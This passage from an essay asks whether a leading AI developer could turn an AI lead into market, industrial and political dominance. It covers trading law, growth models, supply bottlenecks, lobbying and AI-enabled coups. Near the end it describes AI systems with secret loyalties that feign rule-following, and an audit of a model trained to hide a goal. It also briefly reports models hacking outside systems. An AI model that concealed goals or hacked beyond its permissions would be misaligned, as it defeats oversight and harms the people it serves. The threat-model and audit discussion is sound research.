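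All of these tests were far too short to measure skill. Investors often judge a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average yearly return above that of a safe investment, divided by how much its returns vary from year to year. A ratio of 1 is good, but you need about four years of results to be reasonably sure that a strategy with that ratio isn't lucky. The strength of the evidence grows with the square root of time, so two months of results would be enough only for a strategy with a ratio of nearly 5.

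The models are also about a year old, and AI has improved a lot since. Perhaps more importantly, most of the tests resembled Levine's second method, in which someone asks a general-purpose model what to buy. A first developer would be more likely to have its AI build a whole trading firm, with its own data, forecasting models and risk controls. The failures in Alpha Arena are therefore very weak evidence about whether a superhuman AI could trade well, but they do show that good general models don't automatically make money.

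### What market regulation would catch

A lab that traded on its own model's forecasts would probably not break the law. In the United States, insider trading generally means trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty, either to a company's shareholders or to whoever supplied the information. A lab that analyses public data owes no such duty, however good its analysis.

| What the lab or its staff do | Likely treatment in the United States |
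|---|---|
| Trade on the AI's forecasts from public data | Lawful |
| Bet against a rival before releasing a better model | Usually lawful, because the information belongs to the lab |
| Trade on secrets that customers typed into a chatbot | Insider trading, if the lab had promised confidentiality |
| Trade privately on knowledge of an unreleased model | Insider trading by the employee |
| Buy back the lab's own shares while hiding a breakthrough | Insider trading by the company |
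| Place orders it means to cancel, or spread false news | Manipulation or fraud |

The employee's case has a precedent. In 2024 a jury found a biotechnology executive liable for buying options on a similar company after learning that a larger firm was about to buy his employer. European law is stricter about trading by the lab itself. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers anyone who trades on information that they know, or ought to know, is inside information, whether or not they breach a duty. Knowledge of an unreleased model that would clearly hurt a rival's share price might count as inside information, although the regulation generally lets people trade on research based on public data.

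Manipulation is harder to prove when an AI does the trading. The US ban on spoofing, which is placing orders to mislead other traders, applies to a trader who intends to cancel them before anyone accepts them. Goldstein points out that investigators detect collusion between people by looking for communication or shared intent, but algorithms may reach the same result without either. A prosecutor might find only an instruction to make money in the lab's records.

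Regulators can still act quickly against a trader they suspect. In July 2025 India's market regulator accused Jane Street of manipulating a stock index, temporarily barred it from the country's markets and ordered the seizure of about $570 million. Jane Street denied the accusation. The amount was small for the firm, but a trader's profits depend on access to markets, which a government can cut off before a court rules.

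Disclosure rules would make it hard to trade in complete secrecy. In the United States, anyone who acquires more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose it, usually within five business days. Investment managers with more than $100 million in listed shares must publish their holdings every quarter, although most bets against companies don't appear in these reports. Anyone who trades 2 million listed shares or $20 million worth in a day must register as a large trader with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. The SEC can then trace that trader's orders through a database of US stock and options trading. It might notice an extraordinarily successful trader long before the public did, but success alone would give it no reason to intervene.

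Position limits, which cap how much of a contract one trader can hold, would mainly stop a lab from cornering a commodity. Federal limits apply to 25 physical commodities, including wheat, crude oil and gold, and exchanges set limits on options and some other contracts. Ordinary shares, government bonds and most currency trading have no comparable caps. These rules were written to stop fraud and squeezes in particular markets, so a lab that earned $50 billion a year honestly could comply with all of them.

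### Selling AI and selling shares

A developer can also get rich by selling its AI to customers or shares to investors. Anthropic's 2026 stock market listing makes it possible to compare these routes with trading. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The $17 billion is slightly more than Jane Street's trading revenue in the first quarter.

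Anthropic's costs are much higher, though. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) gives a loss of $42 billion for 2025. The company has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can pay this only if sales keep growing quickly or investors keep providing money.

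A developer that investors already believe in can raise money faster by selling shares than any trading operation has ever made it. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, after fees and expenses. That is more than Medallion made in thirty years and about three times Jane Street's record revenue for 2025. Anthropic had to spend a few years building a business before it could sell shares on this scale, but it did not need to trade in secret.

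The company's market value is much larger still, but the company can't spend it. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) put it at roughly $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading, while Tangermann put it at over $1.3 trillion. The lower figure seems to include only existing shares, and the higher one probably also includes shares the company may have to issue later. Anthropic could sell more shares at the market price, but a very large sale would push the price down.

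The main advantage of trading is secrecy, some of which a developer gives up by selling access or shares. Selling access helps followers copy the model. A company that sells shares to the public must publish its accounts and risks, and can't lawfully mislead investors about a breakthrough. Once it is listed, US rules also prevent it from showing important unreleased technology only to favoured investors, unless they agree to keep it confidential. A private company has more freedom, and could raise billions by demonstrating its technology to a few investors. Trading would therefore be most useful to a developer that wanted to hide its progress even from potential investors. Such a developer would need enough money to start with and would have to grow without borrowing much.

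Selling shares also divides the wealth among many owners. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, reports that Amazon holds 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%. Both compete with Anthropic and rent computing power to it. Anthropic has to pay Google at least $121.3 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036, even if it doesn't use all the computing power it has reserved. These payments are part of the spending commitments, so a large part of the money from any success would go to two of its rivals.

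Amazon and Google get no vote in return for their stakes in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes one special share that gives a company owned by the seven founders 50.1% of the votes on general matters, but no right to profits. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect most of the board. If Anthropic's value rose by another trillion dollars, Amazon and Google would gain about $280 billion on paper, but the founders and the trustees would still decide who runs the company.

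## Whether the first developer could dominate physical production

The first developer could raise $100 billion or more for factories by selling shares. But the rest of the world has roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital (the buildings, machines and infrastructure that produce goods and services), and no company could buy more than a small fraction of that. The fourth premise therefore depends on the leader's AI and robots building factories, which would build more robots and factories, until the leader's own industry was larger than everyone else's.

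### How one economy could outgrow the rest

Economies have recently grown exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If two countries grow at the same rate, their relative sizes don't change. For example, the American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and would remain so if both grew at the same rate.

Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought argues that this would change once AI and robots could do all the work. At present a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With robots it could, and the extra workers would produce more output, so the growth rate itself would rise. Davidson illustrates this with a hyperbolic equation:

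Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

Y₀ is an economy's starting output and t is time in years. The growth rate at any moment is a constant, k, times current output, so doubling output doubles the growth rate.

Suppose each economy's growth rate is proportional to its output, and the leader starts with twice the follower's output. If the leader initially grows at 5% a year, the follower initially grows at 2.5%. The leader produces 3 times as much as the follower after 10 years, 5 times as much after 15, and 21 times as much after 19. The equation gives the leader infinite output after 20 years, so it can only describe the period before growth runs into physical limits. It also leaves out anything that moves between the two economies, such as goods or technology.

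Countries that trade freely share the gains from one another's growth, so the size of the whole trading bloc matters more than the size of any member. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could form a bloc and outgrow it. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies already produce that much together, and Davidson thinks the United States could plausibly get there alone through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. The American share can't grow eightfold because it is already a quarter, but if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the share would rise to about 70%. The White House raised the possibility of a similar divergence between countries in *Artificial Intelligence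 and the Great Divergence* (2026).

No country makes everything it needs, however, and even the United States relies on ASML for chipmaking machines. Davidson is not convinced by this objection. He imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts every country's output to a third. A country that had produced most of the world's output would still be ahead, and if its economy then doubled at least once a year, it would soon make up the loss. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to get better terms. But the example assumes that the leader loses no more than anyone else, and a country that depends on foreign chipmaking machines might lose much more.

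Davidson gives more weight to diffusion. Know-how about physical products spreads in many of the same ways as know-how about AI, and a foreign buyer can also take a robot apart to see how it works. The leader's AI would be most valuable when combined with factories and workers, most of which are in other countries. American AI companies would therefore compete to advise, say, German manufacturers, who would build the new robots in Germany and use them to build the next generation there. If only one company had the AI, it could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the gains, and might eventually buy the factories. If several AI companies competed, the manufacturers might keep most of the gains.

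Davidson concludes that a country with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. This would mean blocking sales that its own companies wanted to make. He thinks the most likely case is that allied democracies would do this to authoritarian countries by extending their existing chip export restrictions. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might do it too. He is less certain about the spread of technology than about any other part of the argument.

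The last objection is that outgrowing others sets a dangerous precedent. If 100 people control equal shares of the economy, 51 of them can form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresee this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson doesn't think this worry would stop a single country, because its government could prevent part of the economy from breaking away. A bloc with a shared ideology might also trust its members not to split again.

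A country could also claim resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have vastly more energy than everyone on Earth combined. But a country with 60% of world output might claim only 60% of these resources, which would leave its share unchanged. Davidson thinks space would mainly help a leader make an existing advantage permanent. If the leader's technology reached its limits, other countries would eventually match the technology but not the leader's claims to the solar system. Space would be little help to a company with a lead of a few months, because the company would first have to build an industry on Earth.

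### One company against the rest of the world

A company starts with a far smaller share of world output than the United States, but it can decide as a single organisation what to sell and to whom, so it can refuse trades that would help others catch up more easily than a country can. In Davidson's scenario, a monopoly on frontier AI gives the company nearly all of the world's cognitive labour, and the company has to turn this into more than half of the world's physical capital before the monopoly ends.

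Davidson assumes, in the first developer's favor, that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and then keeps its monopoly for another nine months. If its machines double in number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion, more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion. If they take a year to double, it has about $1.7 trillion after nine months and doesn't pass $400 trillion for more than eight and a half years. Davidson originally expected an initial doubling time of about a year, so he thought the developer probably wouldn't overtake the rest of the world.

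The required doubling time depends mostly on how long the monopoly lasts:

| Starting capital | Time available | Doublings needed to reach $400 trillion | Longest average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 9 months | 8.6 | 32 days |
| $250 billion | 6 months | 10.6 | 17 days |
| $1 trillion | 3 years | 8.6 | 4.2 months |

The target may be too high, because a lot of physical capital is useless for building more machines. But even if the company only had to reach $40 trillion, it would need just over three fewer doublings. Starting with $250 billion, it would still have to double its capital every 25 days to get there in six months.

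Davidson first argued that the company would have to dominate physical production before the rest of the world also had human-level AI, but he later decided that this deadline was too early. He had reasoned that once the rest of the world had human-level AI, its much larger industry would build more machines in a single doubling than the company had ever built. Because manufacturers improve their methods largely through practice, the rest of the world would soon have better technology as well as more factories.

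In a comment on the Forethought essay, he wrote that this ignores how much smarter the company's AI might be by then. After a software intelligence explosion, it could learn much more from each robot than a human-level AI could. The race would start when the explosion ended, because only then could followers catch up with the company's AI. By that point the company would have more powerful AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

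Davidson now thinks that in the most plausible version of this scenario, a company has a lead of about six months, $250 billion of physical capital, and robots that double in number in about a month at first and then faster. If the doubling time stayed at one month, the company would have only $16 trillion of physical capital after six months. If each doubling took 13% less time than the one before, it would barely reach $400 trillion. Davidson still thinks the company would probably fail, but he gives it a better chance than he did before.

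The company would also need suppliers. In the same discussion, one reader argued that superintelligent systems could get around a reluctant ASML by stealing its data, buying the company or paying its suppliers to work for them. Davidson replied that ASML keeps much of its knowledge on computers with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. It also built its factories with many years' worth of parts from those suppliers, so replacing the factories would take many months even for a much better engineer. He added that ASML could wait for a follower to catch up and then deal with whichever company offered more. Davidson thought the reader's best argument was that the leader might sabotage its followers for years, which would leave ASML with nobody to wait for.

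### What sets the doubling time of robots and factories

A robot factory doubles its owner's industry only if the owner can make or buy everything a second factory needs. That includes steel, motors, chips, buildings and electricity, and the machines that make them. The inputs that are slowest to expand tend to limit how fast the owner's industry can grow.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates this pace from US government tables that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumed that AI and robots could do every job but that production otherwise worked as it did in 2017. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and John von Neumann later worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes.

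Robots are only a small part of what limits how fast the economy could grow. If a robot costs $30,000 and replaces labour worth $30 an hour, it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Power plants and buildings take much longer to produce enough to replace themselves, so the economy as a whole would take about a year to double. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* finds that the economy would still double in just over two years if robots and the computing they need both cost ten times as much.

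| Assumptions | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2017 methods, equipment used as much as now | 15 months |
| 2017 methods, equipment used as in an emergency | 11 months |
| Half of output goes to consumers | 20 months |
| Solar, batteries and nuclear power replace fossil fuels | Closer to two years than one |
| Production methods adapted to robots | 4 to 8 months |

*The AI industrial explosion part 3* gives the last estimate, which allows for changes such as cheaper buildings with shorter lives. Even these doubling times are far too long for the company in Davidson's scenario.

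They also describe an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. *Part 1* estimates that such an economy doubles in well under two years, even with construction delays. But today's economy produces too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to grow that fast at first. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the change industry by industry. Machinery and metals double within months, but under the most plausible assumptions energy production takes about four to five years to double, then roughly two more to double again. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year.

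In a simpler calculation, *Part 2* estimates that if investors put 13% of American output into a self-reproducing robot industry every year, the industry would match the existing economy in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, or roughly $30 billion a year, it would take about twelve. The largest AI developers could already afford the smaller amount, so a company could begin without a national effort. But starting small would delay it by years, giving rivals that are only months behind time to catch up.

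Buying existing factories wouldn't save the first developer much time. Binder tested what would happen if the economy could dismantle existing capital and reuse the components. Even with unrealistically little waste, this brought the first doubling of energy production forward by a few months at most. Much of the capital is housing, and most of the rest already produces things that people need.

Binder's estimates deliberately leave out new inventions, which is their main weakness as a test of the scenario. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Davidson and William MacAskill, describes three phases of an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster. First AI directs human workers, then robots and factories build more robots and factories without human workers, and finally machines build things atom by atom. Davidson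 and Hadshar estimated in 2025 that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. Much faster growth, such as doubling every week, would require the more advanced technology of the later phases.

Fast self-reproduction is possible, since some bacteria double in 20 minutes, but nobody has built a machine that reproduces like a bacterium and also produces steel or computer chips. In the discussion of Davidson's essay, one reader suggested that superintelligent systems could work out the theory, then run only the experiments they needed in thousands of laboratories around the world. The reader thought this kind of outcome should be given a probability of more than 5%, and Davidson agreed. Ordinary factories are too slow, so the case for a company outgrowing the world depends heavily on something like this happening within months.

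### The economists' case for bottlenecks

Most economists who study growth don't expect even a yearly doubling. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that "weak links", the tasks that machines can't yet do well, will hold back the rest of production. The related O-ring theory is named after the rubber seal that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to explode in 1986. We each have about 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people did in the 1970s, but we are nowhere near 100 million times as productive, because we still have to decide what to do with them.

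Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate how much output would grow if machines could do some tasks in unlimited amounts:

new output ÷ old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of the economy's costs that goes to the automated tasks, and σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is 0, the economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and if σ is 1, unlimited amounts of one task are enough to make output unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ to 0.3.

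Cognitive work accounts for about a third of the economy's costs. How much output would rise if all of it were automated depends heavily on how easily cognitive work can substitute for physical work, which economists can only estimate roughly. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, output would rise by only about 19%, but with an elasticity of 0.75 it would more than triple.

This is good evidence that an AI without robots would not dominate production, because two thirds of the economy would carry on as before. It is much weaker evidence about a developer that also has good robots. Binder argues that even if people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. For the same case, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives a gain of only about 3.6-fold. The results differ mainly because the formula keeps the same number of people on the remaining task,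 while Binder moves everyone else to it as well. Moving them would take time, since a lawyer can't rewire a house without training, but there is no obvious reason they would stay idle for decades.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, with workers free to move between tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Jones therefore accepts that full automation could make growth explode, but he expects this to take decades because the last few tasks to be automated limit growth until then.

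The historical data may be a poor guide to an AI that can do research. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that the model doesn't distinguish research on AI from other research, so it can't represent recursive self-improvement. It also can't direct new ideas at the worst bottlenecks, where companies would have the most to gain. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, mainly because automation could come sooner than Jones is willing to consider.

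*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. The main disagreement is therefore about the speed of automation, which past data cannot settle.

In Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model, when the supply of a task becomes unlimited, its price falls so far that its share of total income shrinks towards zero. Most of the income then goes to whoever provides the tasks that are still scarce. This may be why software makes up only about 2% of the American economy, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes, even though computing has become so cheap. If thinking became almost free, the owners of land, minerals, power stations and factories could be the ones who got rich. But the model assumes competition. A first developer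 with a monopoly on advanced AI could limit the supply and keep the price high, at least until a follower sold something similar.

Some objections concern particular bottlenecks. A reader of *Part 1* argued that chip production would probably be the main one because it is so complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital the economy would need, but also said that the analysis might have obscured the problem by grouping chips into a larger industry. Energy looks like a firmer constraint, and *The AI industrial explosion part 4* finds that it is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. Minerals matter less, because mining is only about 1% of output and even large cost increases would barely slow growth. Oil would run short once the economy had grown several-fold, but other energy sources could replace it.

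A growing industry creates demand for its own products, because its factories use the machines it makes. This answers another reader of *Part 1*, who asked who would buy all the goods when nobody needs a new car every other day. An arms race could keep the industry growing even if consumers wanted nothing more, though somebody with enough money would still have to want the growth.

### Slow adoption

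The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy "on the timescale of decades" (quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*). In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes three stages: the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and diffusion, in which people start using the products and change how they work. Each stage takes time, and a model that does well on tests may still be a long way from a useful product. Even with very capable robots, a factory owner has to redesign the production line and convince insurers and safety inspectors before replacing the staff.

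Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion by a few years but not prevent it. He compares AI workers to skilled people arriving in an economy, who can use its existing tools and instructions. Generative AI has also spread faster than personal computers or the internet did. A developer that ran its own factories could adopt AI even faster, because it wouldn't have to persuade other companies to change.

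A delay of a few years would make an enormous difference to who owns the machines, though it matters little to Binder's argument that machines will eventually transform production. If it took three years to get robots working reliably in factories, a developer six months ahead in AI would share the industrial explosion with several competitors. To dominate physical production, the first developer needs it to start growing almost immediately and to grow very fast.

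### Who owns the chips, power and factories

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power but a much smaller share of its heavy industry. The table uses figures from Epoch AI, the energy think tank Ember, the World Bank, the International Federation of Robotics and the World Steel Association. Epoch AI's survey covered only part of the world's AI supercomputers, so the first row is the least certain.

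| Share of world total | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer performance, 2025 | 75% | 15% |
| Electricity generation, 2024 | 14% | 33% |
| Manufacturing output, 2023 | 17% | 29% |
| New industrial robots, 2024 | 6% | 54% |
| Steel production, 2024 | 4% | 53% |

China would start an industrial explosion with far more of the relevant factories than the United States. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the industrial one. An American developer a few months ahead would have to overcome China's manufacturing advantage as well as its own commercial rivals.

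Companies have much smaller shares of world production than countries do. The largest steelmaker, China Baowu, produces about 7% of the world's steel, and Toyota makes a little over a tenth of the world's cars. Both lead industries that have been consolidating for decades. A company with half of all physical capital would have a larger share across all industries than either of them has in its own.

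The chip industry is much more concentrated, but mostly in companies that don't build frontier AI. These include TSMC and ASML, as well as SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which supply nearly all of the high-speed memory that advanced AI chips need. Some leading developers don't own most of the chips they use. Anthropic, for example, would need machines it rents from Google and Amazon to overtake those two companies.

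Electricity takes the longest to obtain. At the end of 2024, American power plants and batteries with a combined capacity of about 2,300 gigawatts were waiting for permission to connect to the grid, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is almost twice the capacity of all the country's existing power plants. Projects completed in 2023 had typically taken about five years from their first request to connect. A developer can avoid the queue by generating its own electricity, as Elon Musk's xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis. But only a few companies make large turbines, and by 2025 they had sold several years of production.

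The robot industry is still far smaller than the scenario requires. Companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to the research firm Omdia, and Chinese manufacturers made most of them. *Part 2* reports an Epoch AI estimate that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Companies installed over 500,000 industrial arms in 2024, but most of these repeat fixed movements and would need better control systems to replace people in unfamiliar work.

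This spread of ownership limits how much the leader could acquire in a few months, but it makes a joint refusal to sell unlikely. In the exchange about ASML, the same reader pointed out that firms selling robots, raw materials and ordinary manufacturing would find it very hard to coordinate against a rich buyer. If one steelmaker turned the leader down, another would probably take the order. The leader could expand without anyone's approval, except where it needed a supplier like ASML or a connection to the grid. But it would have to pay its suppliers, who could spend the money on a follower's AI and robots for their own factories.

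## How economic dominance could become political power

A company that owned most of a country's factories would still have to obey that country's laws. The fifth premise is that the first developer could use its economic position to escape government control or to take over the government.

Wealth alone is a poor defence against a government. In 2003 Mikhail Khodorkovsky was the richest man in Russia and gave money to opposition parties. The police arrested him that October, the state broke up his oil company, and he spent ten years in prison. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, Chinese regulators halted the sale of more than $30 billion of shares in Ant Group, which Jack Ma controlled. Ma had recently criticised the regulators in a speech. Courts in democracies usually protect owners from such treatment, but they also rule against companies, and the police enforce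 those rulings.

Judges, police officers and soldiers carry out the orders of a government, not of whoever has the most money. The first developer could get around them only if something changed. The government might come to need the company too much to enforce the law against it. The company might use its money to determine who holds office. AI might replace the people who now refuse illegal orders, or a small group might seize the state outright.

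### A government with one supplier

A government agency that hands its work to an AI system gradually loses the ability to do that work, because it stops training people for it. If only one company can supply the system, that company can ask for higher prices or an exemption from some law, and threaten to withdraw the system if the agency refuses.

Such threats can hurt both sides. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would start retiring Dragon, then the only American spacecraft taking astronauts to the International Space Station, but withdrew the threat within hours. NASA had no quick replacement for Dragon, and SpaceX relied on the government as a customer it could not replace.

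The US Department of Defense had a stronger position in its dispute with Anthropic because it could buy AI from other companies. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that its model Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. In February 2026 the government declared Anthropic a supply chain risk.

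Courts have split over whether the US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different rule. The department can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority held that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work the department considered authorised.

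When a leading AI company refused the US government's terms, the government dropped the company. The government might have given way if the company's model, Claude, had been a year ahead of every alternative. But it could also have ordered the company to keep supplying the model, or seized the data centres in the United States. A supplier's threat to withdraw therefore works only if the government can't run the AI without the supplier.

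The first developer might gain power over foreign governments well before it could challenge its own. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Davidson told Gultasli that the United States might end up controlling nearly all of the most powerful AI, and that access to it could matter as much for national security as access to talented people does now. A small country that relied on one American company would have little to bargain with, and it couldn't seize the company's American data centres.

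### Lobbying and campaign money

AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups before the November 2026 US midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of it went to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

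The AI industry's political money came from two networks that disagree about regulation. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light rules and a national law that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

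In their most expensive fight, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's law on advanced AI, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so neither network gained much from its spending.

By the autumn, AI money had become a liability. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) cites a September poll in which over 75% of people had fears or concerns about the growth of AI. Sledge found that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. In South Carolina, two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".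 The same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with helping to shape key races as the Democrats won control of Congress.

Lobbying attracts less attention from voters and may work better for that reason. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. The watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) adds that members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills related to AI. Meta spent another $5.9 million that quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

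These sums are tiny for the companies involved. Anthropic spent $3.53 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, according to *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, an article on the Norwegian news site digi.no that cites the Financial Times. At its third-quarter revenue rate, the company takes in that much in less than half an hour. If it spent 1% of its revenue on politics, that would be about $680 million a year, more than eight times what all the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races.

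The midterms are therefore a weak test of what a much richer company could buy. Money has diminishing returns in elections, though. Michael Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 presidential primaries and won only American Samoa. A first developer would also have to spend in public view, and voters already dislike the industry. But if it had driven its rivals out of business, it would have one advantage over today's companies, because nobody else in the industry could pay for a campaign against it.

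The industry has had more success with the White House. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a one-page accord on AI safety that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation, with a vague reference to possible laws later. Money can't fully explain the industry's success, because Trump increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. A company that persuades a president not to regulate it also has that influence only while the president agrees.

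### Employees and officials who can refuse

In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly and avoided confronting people. Within three hours, 190 members of parliament had got inside and voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April and named the reluctance of soldiers and police as one reason parliament had been able to vote.

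Davidson told Gultasli that civilian officials can resist an order by questioning it or taking their time over it. *AI-enabled coups* argues that completely obedient AI systems would remove this check.

Employees limit their companies in a similar way. In 2018 thousands of Google's staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and the company let the contract expire. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within five days after nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The staff used their power to support an executive, but the board could not ignore it. AI systems that work for whoever runs the company would not limit its leaders in this way.

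Employees also tell outsiders what happens inside a company. Basu mentions a September 2026 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The report was possible only because someone gave those warnings and someone told the newspaper. Whistleblower laws can protect people who do this, but they don't help if nobody at the company knows enough to report.

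A company could lose human oversight of its research without any executive planning it. AI workers are cheaper and faster than people, and in a race, a company that waits for people to review its research may fall behind. In late 2026, Claude led roughly a quarter of Anthropic's research, and people still supervised that work. But oversight could weaken long before the last employee leaves, because people who no longer understand the work can't tell when something is wrong with it.

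AI could also be a better check on power than people are, because a well-designed AI could refuse every illegal order, while a soldier may obey one out of fear. But somebody has to decide what the AI will refuse, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over that question. A government may not accept a private company deciding which military orders its AI should obey, and citizens may not want the government to decide alone.

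### Seizure of the state by a small group

The most extreme route to political power is a coup. Coups have been very rare in established democracies, but *AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three conditions under which AI could make them easier.

AI could help a small group seize political power in three ways. AI systems in the government or the armed forces could be loyal to a particular leader, regardless of the law. Systems could also have secret loyalties, so that they seem to follow the rules but actually serve someone who helped build them. Finally, a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at things like strategy, weapons design and hacking.

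A head of state could most easily bring about the first condition, since military commanders already take orders from the head of state. The head of a leading AI company could more easily bring about the other two, because the company builds systems that other institutions use and has its best models before anyone else does. None of the three conditions depends on the premises about financial markets and factories.

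The safeguards that they propose are fairly ordinary rules about who controls what:

- Developers and governments should agree on rules that prevent AI from helping with a coup, and should require military AI to follow the law.
- Outside experts should inspect models for hidden loyalties, and developers should protect them from tampering, including by their own senior staff.
- Governments should buy AI from several suppliers, so that one compromised system can't control most of the armed forces.
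- Several bodies, including the legislature, should know what the most capable systems can do and have access to comparable ones.

Inspections for hidden loyalties may be the hardest of these safeguards to get right. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, failed. The result is encouraging for inspectors whom the developer gives such access, but a more capable model could hide a loyalty better. The safeguards would also have to be in place before anyone wanted to break them, because a group that already had exclusive access to the best AI could refuse the inspection.

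### When the state takes over the developer

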